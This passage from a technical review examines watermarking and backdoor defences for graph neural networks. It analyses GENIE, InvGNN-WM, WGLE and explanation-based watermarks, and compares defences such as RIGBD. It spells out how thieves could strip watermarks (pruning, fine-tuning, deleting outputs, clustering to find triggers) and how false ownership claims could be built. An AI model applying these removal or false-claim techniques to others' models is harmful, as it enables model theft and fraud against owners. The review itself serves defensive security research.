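For graph classification, removing nodes also lowered watermark accuracy, but it usually reduced task accuracy so much that the stolen model would lose its value. These results may understate the threat, because Xu and colleagues did not train the models on reduced graphs, and Zhang and colleagues had found that the vote works much better with such training. A thief with a sixth of the graphs could fine-tune the stolen model on reduced versions of them before using the vote.

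### GENIE and its rule for successful removal

*GENIE* (Bachina, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) extended trigger-based watermarks to link prediction. For models that first compute a representation of every node, the owner picks 2% to 15% of the nodes at random, deletes the existing links among them and adds all the missing ones. The owner also replaces the features of each of these nodes with the same secret vector. The model learns to give the opposite of its usual answer for pairs of nodes that carry the vector.

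SEAL, another link predictor, classifies the small subgraph around each pair of nodes. For this model, the owner selects some of the training subgraphs, replaces the features of every node in them with the secret vector, and reverses the subgraphs' labels.

During training, the model alternates between an update on ordinary data and an update on watermark data. This alternation makes a large difference in link prediction. Bachina and colleagues also embedded the same watermark by Xu's method, which trains on marked examples alone at the end. The model's performance on arXiv, a network of scientific collaborators, fell from 99% to 21% with Xu's method, but only to 98% with alternating updates.

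These percentages are AUC values (areas under the ROC curve). The AUC of a link predictor is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen real link above a randomly chosen non-link, so guessing gives 50%. On the secret pairs, Bachina and colleagues measure AUC against the reversed labels. A model without the watermark tends to recognise the true links, so it should score far below 50%. Newly watermarked models scored at least 84% on these pairs in every main test, and their AUC on the ordinary task fell by less than two points.

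The procedure for choosing a threshold again starts with ten innocent and ten marked models. It fits a smooth curve to each group's watermark scores, draws five million simulated scores from each curve and picks a threshold that separates all the innocent scores from all the marked ones. A theorem then bounds the error rate at one in a million with about 99% confidence. The theorem applies to the fitted curves, and real models' scores may not follow those curves so far from the observed values. With only four models of each kind, the threshold for a GCN on arXiv averaged 7.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.2 points.

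Bachina and colleagues tested 21 removal methods, including extraction, pruning, fine-tuning and combinations of them. They counted a removal as successful only if the watermark's AUC fell below the threshold and task AUC fell by no more than 10%. By this rule, removal succeeded in eight of 147 tests on GCNs: one of 35 with query access only, four of 70 with full access to the model, and three of 42 with combined attacks.

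The second condition reasonably assumes that a thief wants a model worth selling. The less loss the thief will accept, the stronger the watermark looks. The number of removals with full access falls from four to three if the thief accepts a loss of at most 5%, and to zero at 2.5%. The limit is generous for a very good model. A 10% drop from an AUC of 98% would raise the share of wrongly ranked pairs from 2% to about 12%, which customers would probably notice.

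In the 35 tests that pruned 80% of a GCN's weights, with or without fine-tuning afterwards, the number of successful removals depended much more on the watermark threshold than on the limit on lost task performance. No watermark in these tests fell below the threshold with a performance loss of more than 10%. But the threshold on arXiv was only 10%, so a watermark with an AUC of 13.9% still counted as intact. A model with that score has almost stopped reversing its answers, and the owner can recognise it only because models without the watermark score even lower, between 1% and 7%. If an ownership claim required an AUC of at least 50%, the number of successful removals would rise from four to ten.

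The table gives some results for GCNs and two for other models. "Retraining" means replacing the last layer with a random one and then fine-tuning all the layers.

| Model and graph | Treatment | Watermark AUC | Threshold | Task AUC before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, arXiv | pruning 80%, retraining | 13.9% | 10.0% | 98.1%, 95.8% |
| GCN, USAir | pruning 80%, retraining | 47.8% | 49.7% | 88.3%, 84.5% |
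| GCN, PPI | pruning 80%, retraining | 27.1% | 32.8% | 94.7%, 91.9% |
| GraphSAGE, arXiv | fine-tuning all layers | 19.7% | 29.0% | 99.4%, 99.4% |
| SEAL, Power | retraining | 18.4% | 40.6% | 85.6%, 83.1% |

The GraphSAGE result is more worrying for an owner than any of the eight failures on GCNs. Ordinary fine-tuning on half of the test data removed the watermark at no cost to the task, and without any pruning. The headline count leaves this out because it covers only GCNs. (The published scores of the innocent GraphSAGE models on arXiv are identical to those for the Power dataset, evidently by mistake, so readers cannot check the 29% threshold.)

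Bachina and colleagues also seem to apply their rule inconsistently. They count one combined attack as a successful removal although it left the watermark's AUC on arXiv at 14.3%, and they count 13.9% on the same graph as survival. Another of the three combined attacks they count as successful left the AUC on PPI at 38.5%, above the printed threshold of 32.8%. Applying the thresholds strictly would reduce the watermark's eight failures to six.

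Randomized subsampling removed GENIE's watermark on only one of seven graphs, even though the thief set 80% of the features to zero. This is probably because GENIE's trigger fills a node's whole feature vector, so the remaining 20% is still distinctive. Xu's node trigger, by contrast, uses only 20 features.

GENIE also prevents an accuser from choosing test queries after the fact to exploit a model's errors. Before training, a neutral judge generates the watermark data from the owner's graph and publishes a cryptographic hash of it, a short code that would change if anyone altered the data. In a dispute, the suspect gives the model to the judge, who checks the owner's data against the hash before running the test.

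A thief might still add a second watermark to the stolen model and claim to be the owner. On NS, a network of researchers, the original watermark stayed above its threshold until the thief had trained the second one for about 250 rounds. By then, the model had lost more than 10% of its task performance. Before that, the thief's model contained both watermarks, while the owner could produce a version with only the original.

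### Defences against malicious triggers as removal tools

At least one backdoor defence can also erase a watermark. Xu and colleagues tested their node watermark against randomized subsampling, which other researchers had proposed as a defence against SBA, and found that it erased the watermark.

Xu and colleagues left out two well-known defences from image classification. Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct a trigger by optimisation, and activation clustering groups training examples by a model's internal responses to them. The researchers argue that a thief lacks the training data both defences need, and that Neural Cleanse cannot reconstruct large triggers.

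For graph classification, that argument has weakened since 2021. GCleaner and GraphNAD need only the finished model and a few clean graphs, and the thief in Xu's fine-tuning test has more than enough clean graphs. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Bachina and colleagues included these methods in their removal tests. GCleaner worked well against SBA, and the version of Xu's watermark in real graphs uses nearly the same trigger, so GCleaner might well remove it too. Its effect on the version in artificial graphs is harder to predict, because GCleaner attaches its candidate patterns to ordinary graphs, where the model may not respond to the pattern.

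The defences that can find feature triggers in node classification, such as DShield and CoGBD, need the marked training graph. Xu's node watermark takes its trigger from an explainability-based attack, probably EBA, which DShield stopped on Cora. If it is EBA, the watermark is safe from DShield only while the marked data stay secret.

Verification can reveal part of that secret. All the marked nodes have the same value in the same 20 positions, so a suspect who logged the owner's 30 queries might be able to group them by similarity. The suspect could then block such queries, or give the nodes sensible labels and fine-tune the model on them. A thief with only the model and clean data could not do this. GENIE avoids the problem because the suspect never sees the queries, but it requires the suspect to hand over the model, either voluntarily or by court order. Bachina and colleagues concede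 that their protection fails if the watermark data leak.

Downer and colleagues also object that an attacker could disrupt this kind of watermark by poisoning the data. This is a threat mainly if the attacker can alter the owner's training data, which an ordinary thief cannot do.

### Owners and users want opposite things

An owner needs the hidden response to survive anything a thief might do to the model, but a customer who licenses the model has good reasons to do many of the same things. The customer may fine-tune the model to adapt it to their own data, prune it so that it takes less compute to run, or clean it to protect against backdoors that somebody else may have planted.

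The watermark itself can also put the customer at risk, because anyone who learns the pattern can use it. Suppose a payment company licenses a fraud detector whose owner marked it with Xu's feature trigger and chose "legitimate" as the target class. If account holders control the 20 features in the trigger, a criminal who obtained the secret from the owner could set the same features on a fraudulent account, and the model would probably approve it. Choosing "fraudulent" as the target class would be safer, since a leak would then cause false alarms instead of missed fraud. Using artificial graphs for the watermark may also be safer, but only if the pattern has no effect in real graphs, which the owner would have to test.

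If the owner told the customer that a watermark exists, without revealing it, the two sides could agree on how the customer may modify the model. This would not help the customer distinguish the watermark from a malicious backdoor. A customer who cleans the model as a precaution may therefore accidentally destroy the owner's evidence, so a missing watermark is not by itself a sign of theft.

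## Watermarks that do not depend on a misclassified trigger

A trigger-based watermark trains a model to make a particular mistake when its input contains a trigger pattern. Pruning or further training can weaken the watermark, and anyone who learns the pattern can cause the mistake on purpose. Designers have moved away from such watermarks for these reasons, and because the pattern can be found in the training data and false ownership claims are easy to make.

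Downer and colleagues rebuilt Xu and colleagues' node watermark, which writes one fixed value into the same features of every marked node, and then removed it in three steps:

1. They split the training nodes of each class into two clusters by their features and picked the class with the most clearly separated clusters.
2. In that class, they looked for a cluster whose nodes all had the same non-zero value in the same positions. These positions are the trigger.
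3. They set those features to zero, let the model label the nodes again and fine-tuned it on the new labels.

Watermark accuracy fell from 87% to 22% on Cora, from 100% to 14% on CiteSeer and from 90% to 24% on PubMed. Accuracy on the ordinary task fell by at most 0.3 points. However, the attack requires the marked training data, so a thief who has only the model cannot use it.

Li and Liu (2025), in *WGLE*, also raise the problem of accusers who present a model's natural errors as a watermark. For example, PubMed has only three classes, so a model with 85% accuracy would give the same wrong label to roughly 1,000 nodes or more.

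### Teaching a model to measure connectivity

Li and Shen (2025), in *Robust and Hard-to-Remove GNN Watermarking via Topological Invariant Perception*, train the model to measure a property of secret graphs. Their method, InvGNN-WM, uses *algebraic connectivity*, which is low for graphs that are easy to cut into separate pieces. It is the second-smallest eigenvalue, $\lambda_2$, of the Laplacian matrix $L = D - A$, where $D$ is now the diagonal matrix of the nodes' numbers of neighbours. For a path of three nodes and a triangle, the matrices are

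$$L_{\text{path}}=\begin{bmatrix}1&-1&0\\-1&2&-1\\0&-1&1\end{bmatrix},\qquad L_{\text{triangle}}=\begin{bmatrix}2&-1&-1\\-1&2&-1\\-1&-1&2\end{bmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues are 0, 1 and 3 for the path and 0, 3 and 3 for the triangle, so $\lambda_2$ is 1 for the path and 3 for the triangle. Multiplying the vector $(1, 0, -1)$ by $L_{\text{path}}$ leaves it unchanged, and multiplying it by $L_{\text{triangle}}$ gives $(3, 0, -3)$, which confirms both values. Joining the two ends of the path triples its connectivity. A graph in two separate pieces has $\lambda_2 = 0$.

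Li and Shen rescale $\lambda_2$ for each dataset so that its 5th percentile across the training graphs becomes 0 and its 95th becomes 1, and clip values outside that range. A rescaled value of at least 0.5 encodes the bit 1, and a lower value encodes 0. If the two percentiles were 0 and 4, the path's rescaled value would be 0.25, which encodes 0, and the triangle's would be 0.75, which encodes 1.

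The owner's secret graphs, called *carriers*, start as ordinary training graphs with at most 32 nodes. The owner repeatedly replaces two edges, $a$–$b$ and $c$–$d$, with $a$–$d$ and $c$–$b$. This keeps each node's number of neighbours the same but can change the connectivity of the whole graph. The owner rejects a carrier if it appears to have the same structure as a known graph or makes the carriers' overall statistics look unusual. A GNN trained to tell carriers from ordinary PROTEINS graphs was right only 51.3% of the time, which suggests that a suspect would struggle to filter them out, though each test set had only about 26 graphs.

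During training, the model minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \beta\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\Big(s_\theta(G_k)-\tilde\lambda_2(G_k)\Big)^2,$$

where $G_k$ is one of the $m$ carriers, $\tilde\lambda_2$ is its rescaled connectivity and $s_\theta$ is the model's estimate of it. In the main version, the estimate comes from an extra output on top of the same GNN layers that serve the ordinary task.

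To test a suspect model, the owner sends it 128 carriers, turns each of the model's estimates into a bit and counts how many bits match. At least 94 matches (73.4%) support a claim of ownership. If an innocent model's bits were fair coin flips, it would reach that threshold about six times in 100 million tests.

### Ordinary edits and a targeted attack

Each cell in the table gives accuracy on the ordinary task and then watermark accuracy, averaged over three models.

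| Edit | Cora, GCN | PROTEINS, GIN |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0%, 99.0% | 72.5%, 89.8% |
| Pruning 40% of weights | 86.4%, 97.1% | 71.6%, 92.4% |
| Fine-tuning, 20 epochs | 87.3%, 98.2% | 73.1%, 93.8% |
| Distillation | 86.5%, 90.1% | 72.0%, 81.3% |
| Quantization to 4 bits | 86.3%, 96.1% | 72.1%, 90.4% |

Quantization stores each weight with less precision to save memory. The watermark stayed above the threshold after every edit, but these edits are mild. A trigger-style watermark that Li and Shen built for comparison also kept 79% accuracy on PROTEINS after distillation, only slightly less than InvGNN-WM.

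The difference was larger under an attack by someone who knows how the method works but does not have the carriers. The attacker makes 128 imitation carriers by the same procedure and fine-tunes the model to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + 0.5\,\cdot\,\text{average of }\big(s_\theta(G)-0.5\big)^2 ,$$

which pushes the estimates towards the boundary between 0 and 1. On PROTEINS, InvGNN-WM's watermark accuracy fell to 78.4%, or 100 or 101 matches in each of the three models. The three watermarks tested alongside it fell to between 55% and 62%. Task accuracy was almost unchanged.

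InvGNN-WM therefore survived by a margin of six or seven matches, but the attack was not designed to push any estimate across the boundary. The formula for connectivity is public, so an attacker could compute it for the imitation carriers and train the model to output the opposite. Li and Shen do not include this attack, which would probably do more damage.

### An output that a thief can delete

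Customers have no use for the connectivity estimate, so a thief loses nothing by removing it. Li and Shen tested this removal and several other attacks on PROTEINS. They also tested a second version of the watermark, which has no extra output and computes the estimate from the model's ordinary class scores (the *logits*).

| Version | Attack | Task accuracy | Matches (94 needed) |
|---|---|---|---|
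| Extra output | none | 72.5% | 115 |
| Extra output | deleting the output | 72.5% | no answer |
| Extra output | resetting the output's weights | 72.5% | 63 |
| Extra output | imitating only the ordinary outputs | 72.1% | no answer |
| Extra output | fine-tuning, 300 epochs | 72.8% | 90 |
| Extra output | pruning 50%, then retraining | 71.7% | 93 |
| Class scores | none | 72.3% | 118 |
| Class scores | retraining the last layers | 71.6% | 108 |
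| Class scores | imitating the ordinary outputs | 71.9% | 98 |
| Class scores | fine-tuning, 300 epochs | 72.5% | 103 |

All five attacks on the extra output defeated the test while reducing task accuracy by less than one point. The 81.3% after distillation in the earlier table therefore depends on the unlikely assumption that the thief's imitation also has a connectivity output.

The watermark leaves a trace in the shared layers. When Li and Shen froze these layers and trained a new connectivity output on other graphs, it recovered 79% of the owner's bits, compared with 59% for a model without a watermark. An owner with access to a suspect model's internals might still be able to test for the watermark this way after a thief had deleted the original output, although the test would need a new threshold.

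The version that uses class scores is harder to remove because a thief who deleted the scores would have little left to sell, except perhaps bare labels. In a larger test with 300 owners per dataset, it detected 98% of unmodified copies on PROTEINS and 100%, after rounding, on the molecule dataset NCI1, but only 74% and 82% of distilled copies. The table's average of 98 matches on PROTEINS comes from only three models, all of which passed, so it does not show that about a quarter of distilled copies would escape detection.

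This version is also closer to a trigger-based watermark than it first appears. The owner combines the class scores $z_1$ and $z_2$ with fixed coefficients, which are $-1$ and $1$ for a model with two scores. The estimate is then

$$s_\theta = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_2-z_1)}} = \frac{e^{z_2}}{e^{z_1}+e^{z_2}},$$

which is simply the model's probability for the second class. All the datasets in the tests of this version have two classes, so the owner was in effect teaching the model to put secret graphs into chosen classes. The carriers share no fixed pattern, and rewired graphs have no true label to get wrong, so this is still harder to find than an ordinary trigger.

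It also means the false-positive rate depends on the task. If well-connected proteins tend to belong to one class, the answers of a model without the watermark will not behave like coin flips. Li and Shen calibrate the threshold on such models, but their formula for the error rate assumes that these models match half the bits on average.

### What the hardness proof covers

Li and Shen also prove that a certain kind of removal is *NP-complete*, which means that no known method solves every case of it efficiently. The proof uses a simplified model, in which bit $k$ is

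$$\mathbb{1}\Big[\sum_j a_{kj}\,\theta_j \ge b_k\Big],\qquad a_{kj}\ge 0 .$$

Each bit is 1 if a weighted sum of the parameters $\theta_j$, with no negative weights, reaches a threshold $b_k$. The question is whether a thief can flip every bit by changing at most $B$ parameters, each by at least a fixed amount.

This contains an older problem, *set cover*, which asks whether a few sets can together include every item on a list. Here the parameters are the sets and the bits are the items. Suppose parameter 1 affects bits 1 and 2, parameter 2 affects bits 2 and 3, and parameter 3 affects only bit 3. No single parameter affects all three bits, but parameters 1 and 2 together do. With thousands of parameters and bits, it can be extremely hard to find the fewest parameters that together affect every bit.

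A thief does not have to solve this problem. A copy with 115 matches escapes detection if it loses 22 of them. Flipping all 128 bits would be a mistake, because an innocent model would almost never get every bit wrong. A thief can also change more than a few parameters, since fine-tuning changes all of them slightly. In the proof's construction, a thief who raised every parameter could flip all the bits at once.

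The result is also about the worst case, so it does not show that any particular watermark is hard to remove. A real GNN is not a weighted sum of its parameters, and the theorem does not cover deleting the extra output or the version that uses class scores. Li and Shen state these limits and base their practical claims on the experiments.

### A watermark in feature explanations

Downer and colleagues leave the model's predictions alone and mark which features seem to explain them. The explainers discussed earlier search for important parts of a graph. Here, an explanation is a list with one number for each feature, computed for a group of nodes. The number for a feature is high if nodes that are similar in that feature also tend to get similar predictions. A single regression gives the whole list:

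$$e = (K^{\top}K+\lambda I)^{-1}K^{\top}\ell .$$

Each column of $K$ holds the similarities between all pairs of nodes on one feature, $\ell$ holds the similarities between their predictions, and $\lambda$ keeps the solution stable.

The owner picks four random groups of training nodes, each with 0.5% of the total, and a secret sequence $w$ of plus and minus signs. Training then adds a penalty for every marked feature $j$ in every group $i$ whose number does not have the required sign:

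$$\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\max\big(0,\;\epsilon - w_j\,e_{ij}\big).$$

The constant $\epsilon$ sets how far each number should be from zero on the correct side. The owner leaves the nodes in the secret groups out of ordinary training, so no node is ever given a false label.

**Verification.** The owner shows the four groups to a verifier, who queries the model and counts the features that have the same sign in all four explanations. The verifier does not need to know $w$. If signs were random, four explanations would agree on a given feature with probability $2\times 0.5^4 = 1/8$. PubMed has 500 features, so random groups would agree on 62.5 of them on average, with a standard deviation of about 7.4. About 80 agreements would be significant at the 1% level, the threshold that Downer and colleagues use. In practice, the verifier measures the usual number of agreements on random groups from the same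 graph.

The watermark passed this test on all the datasets in the main experiments. It appears to have lowered test accuracy by 4.4 to 4.8 points on PubMed and by up to 2.6 points on a graph of Amazon photo products. The main table shows these losses as gains, but its column headings for GCN, SGC and GraphSAGE are evidently reversed, because another table lists the lower figures as those of the marked models.

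In GraphSAGE models, pruning damaged the watermark only once it had also reduced task accuracy. Fine-tuning at a tenth of the original learning rate left the watermark intact for at least 25 epochs. Fine-tuning at the full rate removed it quickly, but also made the model much worse on its original training data. Watermarks in GCN and SGC models were less robust to fine-tuning on PubMed and to pruning on the Amazon graph.

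The method was not clearly better at surviving ordinary fine-tuning than the trigger it is meant to replace. On CiteSeer, fine-tuning reduced the evidence for the watermark from 12.4 to 3.6 standard deviations above chance, while Xu and colleagues' trigger still worked on 100% of queries.

The watermark did worst against distillation, which removed it completely. The imitation's explanations agreed no more than expected by chance, with p-values of 0.35 and 0.23 in the two settings tested. Downer and colleagues propose adding a small secret signal to the original model's class scores, so that an imitation learns it too. This lowered the p-values to 0.037 and 0.025, which is significant at the 5% level but not at their own 1% threshold. A thief who has the model itself could leave the signal out before distilling the model.

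### One bit for each edge

WGLE, the method of Li and Liu, stores its watermark in edges. (Tingzhi Li is not the Li of InvGNN-WM or of PGNNCert.) For an edge between nodes $u$ and $v$, it compares how similar the model's predictions for the two nodes are with how similar their features are:

$$\text{LDDE}(u,v)=\cos(\hat{y}_u,\hat{y}_v)-\cos(x_u,x_v).$$

LDDE stands for "layer-wise distance difference on an edge", and $\hat{y}$ is a rescaled version of the predicted probabilities. A positive LDDE encodes a 1 and a negative LDDE a 0. For example, if the features have a similarity of 0.60 and the predictions 0.58, the bit is 0. Raising the similarity of the predictions to 0.62 changes the bit to 1, and can do so without changing either predicted label.

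The owner chooses edges whose values are already close to zero, so that small changes are enough to flip their signs. The chosen edges also link nodes with different labels. Such edges are uncommon in most graphs, so changing their values should affect fewer other edges. Fine-tuning then adjusts the signs to encode the owner's message while the model keeps learning its ordinary task. In an example with 200 bits, the share of correct bits rose from 46% to 98% for GraphSAGE on the Amazon photo graph.

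To verify ownership, the owner sends the suspect a single graph, usually the training graph, reads the signs of the chosen edges and compares them with a list of issued messages. Each customer's copy can carry a different message, so a match also identifies the copy that leaked. A single query takes little effort and is inconspicuous, but sending the training graph reveals it to a suspected thief. The suspect must also return probabilities, because the formula needs similarities that labels alone do not provide.

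Li and Liu report perfect verification accuracy across six datasets and six GNN designs, with an average loss of 0.85 percentage points on the ordinary task. They also report that the watermark survives pruning and fine-tuning and carries over to an imitation of the model. Xu and colleagues' trigger did not carry over in Li and Liu's tests, although it survived distillation in Xu and colleagues' own tests.

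WGLE is weakest when the training graph is small, because the graph may have too few suitable edges. The owner then has to generate an artificial graph, and Li and Liu concede that the watermark no longer survives imitation. This is probably because the imitating model is trained on ordinary data, which doesn't require it to match the original model's behaviour on an artificial graph.

Unlike a leaked trigger, a leaked WGLE message would not let a criminal choose the model's prediction. This removes the danger to customers, but false claims are still possible.

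### False claims without misclassified examples

All three methods can still support a false claim if the accuser chooses the evidence after seeing the model's outputs. An accuser could send about 256 rewired graphs to a model that has no InvGNN-WM watermark. By chance, the model would output the bit the accuser needs for about half of them, and the accuser could present those 128 as the secret carriers. With WGLE, an accuser could choose edges from a large graph so that their signs encode any message.

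The explanation-based test is open to the same trick. A false accuser needs only a set of node groups that passes, and at a 1% threshold about one random set in 100 should. After querying the nodes once, the accuser could test thousands of sets on their own computer. They would not have to find the owner's groups or the set with the most agreements. Downer and colleagues show that a random search would almost never find the owner's groups, since the Amazon graph has about $6\times10^{245}$ possible sets of four groups, and they argue that finding the set with the most agreements is NP-hard.

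A stricter threshold would make this harder, since the watermarks on three citation graphs averaged between 7.7 and 13.2 standard deviations above chance. It would also make the watermark easier to remove. After fine-tuning, the watermark on CiteSeer was 3.6 standard deviations above chance, and about one random set in 6,000 would score that high.

The remedy is to commit to the evidence in advance, as GENIE's judge does by publishing a hash. Li and Shen recommend that, before releasing the model, the owner publish a timestamped cryptographic commitment to the carriers, their bits, the decoding rule and the threshold. In a dispute, an independent auditor would check this material and run the test exactly as specified. If two claimants both pass, Li and Shen would consider the result inconclusive, even if one commitment is older, and would look at training records and licences.

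### A certified watermark, and a comparison of triggers

*FedGMark* (2024), by Yang, Li and colleagues, who also developed the federated voting defence, uses triggers again but adds a guarantee against removal. It protects models that several parties train together. The GNN consists of several submodels that vote on each prediction, so an attacker who rewrites a few layers can corrupt only the submodels that contain them. If eight submodels all give the owner's chosen label, for instance, rewriting three still leaves a majority of five. The guarantee does not cover fine-tuning every submodel, which changes too many of them, or training an imitation from scratch, which produces a different model.

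FedGMark also directly compares feature and structural triggers for watermarks, which few papers do. On MUTAG, with similar accuracy on the ordinary task, watermark accuracy was 0.78 for a feature trigger, 0.90 for a structural trigger and 0.92 for both. The model evidently learned the structural pattern more easily, and adding features helped little. MUTAG has only 188 graphs, so the difference between 0.90 and 0.92 could be at most four graphs. Its nodes are atoms described mainly by their type, which makes it hard to create a distinctive feature pattern. The ranking might be different on a citation graph with hundreds of features.

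These figures measure how well the model learned each pattern, not how much of it would survive an attack. For example, models learned Xu and colleagues' feature trigger on CiteSeer almost perfectly, but heavy pruning still erased it.

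## How the defences are tested, and why results differ

The attack success rate (ASR) against RIGBD, which finds poisoned nodes by dropping random edges, was at most 0.3% in its designers' tests but averaged 55% in another group's. Gaps like this make it risky to rank the defences by their published results. The tests also differ in their tasks, their triggers and what is available to the defender.

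| Defence | Task | Triggers tested | What the defender has | What it does | Adaptive attack tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature noise | link prediction | injected nodes | finished model, list of injected nodes | disrupts | no |
| Randomized subsampling | graph classification | edges | model and training data | disrupts | no, but small triggers have a certificate |
| Prune | node classification | injected nodes | poisoned graph | detects | UGBA, which defeats it |
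| Outlier detection | node classification | injected nodes | poisoned graph | detects | DPGBA, which defeats it |
| SimGuard | node classification | injected nodes | poisoned graph | detects | by its designers, failed |
| DShield | mainly node classification | injected nodes, features | poisoned graph | detects and unlearns | by its designers, failed |
| RGMoE | node classification | injected nodes | poisoned graph | disrupts | no |
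| RIGBD | node classification | injected nodes, later features | poisoned graph | detects and unlearns | only triggers with two links |
| CoGBD | node classification | injected nodes, features | poisoned graph | detects and unlearns | no |
| PRAETORIAN | node classification | injected nodes | poisoned graph | detects and unlearns | by its designers, partly successful |
| Downer and colleagues' vote | graph classification | edges | poisoned graphs, 50 clean graphs | detects | by its designers, small effect |
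| GCleaner | graph classification | edges, sometimes with features | finished model, a few clean graphs | repairs | by its designers, weakened the attack |
| Pruning, fine-tuning and imitation | all three | watermarks | finished model, some clean data | repairs, for a thief | against Xu and colleagues' watermark and InvGNN-WM |

None of the tests of RIGBD, CoGBD and PRAETORIAN used a purely structural trigger. Every attack in these tests except SPEAR injects nodes with their own features. Pan and Chen call these injection attacks "subgraph-based". Their proof assumes that such attacks leave all features unchanged, but they tested no attack that does. Success against UGBA therefore doesn't show whether a defence would stop an attacker who only rewired existing nodes.

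The results in the last column also vary with each paper's main contribution. Prune and outlier detection each failed against an attack that was the main contribution of the paper proposing the defence. DShield, SimGuard and PRAETORIAN mostly withstood adaptive attacks, but their own designers built those attacks. The results may all be correct, but these designers had little reason to search hard for an attack that would break their own defence.

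### The usual test for node classification

Zhang and colleagues, who designed RIGBD, follow almost the same procedure as Pan and Chen and Yang and colleagues, who designed PRAETORIAN:

1. They split the graph into a training part with 80% of the nodes and a test part with 20%.
2. The attacker learns to generate triggers on the training part, chooses the nodes to poison and attaches a trigger to each, usually of three nodes.
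3. The defender trains a model on the poisoned training part.
4. The attacker attaches triggers to half of the test nodes, which the researchers use to measure the ASR. They use the other half to measure clean accuracy.

Each result is the average of five runs. In each run on Cora, about 271 of the 2,708 nodes are test nodes that receive triggers. PRAETORIAN's attack success rate of 0.09% against SBA on Cora therefore amounts to about one node across all five runs, so ranking defences on this dataset by tenths of a percentage point is pointless.

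The fourth step can also distort clean accuracy. If the two halves stay connected, a clean test node with three neighbours has an 87.5% chance that at least one carries a trigger. In a two-layer GNN, the trigger's features can then reach the clean node. A real attacker would probably attach far fewer triggers, so the test may exaggerate how much an attack lowers accuracy.

**Nodes that already belong to the target class.** Yang and colleagues leave these nodes out when they calculate the ASR. The other two papers' descriptions of the procedure mention no such exclusion. Suppose a share $q$ of the triggered nodes belongs to the target class and the model assigns a share $r$ of these to it, correctly. Including them gives

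$$\text{ASR}_{\text{all}} = q\,r + (1-q)\,\text{ASR}_{\text{others}} .$$

With $q=0.2$ and $r=0.9$, a defence that stopped every attack on the other classes would still have an ASR of 18%.

**Attack strength.** In Yang and colleagues' tests on Cora, with ten poisoned nodes and no defence, DPGBA's ASR was 75% with one-node triggers, 92% with three nodes and 97% with five. Poisoning 160 nodes instead of ten raised the ASR with three-node triggers to 99%, but lowered clean accuracy from 82% to 78%.

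Poisoning more nodes can make an attack easier to stop, because it gives the defence more examples. Pan and Chen varied the number of poisoned nodes in OGB-arxiv. Against GTA, the CoGBD defence left an attack success rate (ASR) of 6.1% when the attacker poisoned 113 nodes and at most 0.3% for 339 or more. Against SPEAR, which changes only features, the ASR instead rose from 0.06% with 113 poisoned nodes to 3.9% with 1,017, while the share of poisoned nodes that CoGBD found fell from 99% to 77%. Whether CoGBD looks better against GTA or SPEAR therefore depends on the number of poisoned nodes in the test.

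Yang and colleagues tuned the older defences on a validation set without using any information about the test triggers, and they consider this favourable to those defences. Whether it is depends on the score they used to choose between settings, which they do not specify. If they used accuracy on clean data, the search would favour settings that change the model least, and those may also defend least.

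**Filters at test time.** With outlier detection in place, GTA had an attack success rate (ASR) of 98% on Cora in Yang and colleagues' tests, but 0.04% in Zhang and colleagues' tests. This could be because Yang and colleagues ran the filters only during training. But all three papers report an ASR of 0.01% or less on OGB-arxiv, so filtering during training was evidently enough on that dataset.

### The dispute over RIGBD

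Two papers from May 2026 report retests of RIGBD with very different results. Pan and Chen found that it kept the ASR of every attack with injected nodes below 15%. Yang and colleagues measured an average ASR of 55.40%, with 95.48% for UGBA on PubMed. The table shows the three attacks that both groups tested. For the same attacks and graphs, Zhang and colleagues originally reported an ASR of at most 0.03%.

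| Graph | Poisoned nodes, Pan and Chen | Poisoned nodes, Yang and colleagues | ASR for GTA, UGBA, DPGBA, Pan and Chen | ASR for GTA, UGBA, DPGBA, Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 40 | 10 | 10%, 13%, 12% | 58%, 93%, 75% |
| PubMed | 160 | 40 | 2%, 12%, 2% | 78%, 95%, 96% |
| Flickr | 160 | 160 | 0%, 0%, 10% | 45%, 0%, 86% |
| OGB-arxiv | 565 | 565 | 0%, 0%, 0% | 95%, 0%, 61% |

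The averages for these 12 combinations are 5% and 65%, a larger gap than the one between the headline figures. Yang and colleagues' average of 55% also includes the SBA attack, against which RIGBD did better.

The data split, trigger size and final model cannot explain the gap, because all three papers used an 80/20 split, triggers of at most three nodes and a two-layer GCN. The choice of which nodes to count cannot explain it either. By the formula above, the ASR among nodes from other classes is at most $\text{ASR}_{\text{all}}/(1-q)$. Pan and Chen measured an ASR of 0% for GTA on OGB-arxiv, so excluding nodes from the target class would still leave 0%. The undefended attack was also about equally strong in the two retests, with an ASR of 93% to 94%.

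The number of poisoned nodes cannot fully explain why the two groups' results for RIGBD differ. The gap is widest on Cora and PubMed, where Yang and colleagues poisoned a quarter as many nodes as Pan and Chen. On these two graphs, the three attacks' average success rate against RIGBD was 82% in Yang and colleagues' tests and 9% in Pan and Chen's. But on Flickr and OGB-arxiv, where both groups poisoned the same number of nodes, the averages were still 48% and 2%.

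Yang and colleagues tried to find the cause. UGBA's ASR against RIGBD rose from 0.44% to 92.44% when they reduced the number of poisoned nodes from 40 to 10 and changed the setting `prune_thr` from 0.5 to 0.1. Their version of RIGBD can work, since it held ASR to 0.44% in the first test. But they changed two things at once, so the experiment doesn't show which one mattered. They also don't define `prune_thr`. If it is the share of edges that RIGBD drops, the second test didn't use the recommended value of 0.5.

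Their explanation is also inconsistent. They first describe RIGBD as brittle against weaker attacks, then attribute its failure to strong attacks, which connect the trigger to the target with so many edges that some always survive. But they report that GTA and UGBA attached only one trigger node to each target on PubMed and OGB-arxiv, and RIGBD at its default setting would remove that one link in about half of its rounds. On OGB-arxiv, each DPGBA trigger had three links, which may have helped that attack, but extra links cannot explain GTA's ASR of 95% on the same graph.

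Another possible explanation is a ranking error, since RIGBD takes its target class from the single most unstable node. If that node is clean and the next nodes in the ranking are poisoned, the search stops immediately because their labels differ from its label. RIGBD then flags only the clean node, and the final model trains on all the poisoned nodes.

This mistake is more likely if the attacker poisons few nodes. If each poisoned node independently had a 10% chance of outranking every clean node, at least one would do so 98.5% of the time with 40 poisoned nodes, but only 65% of the time with 10.

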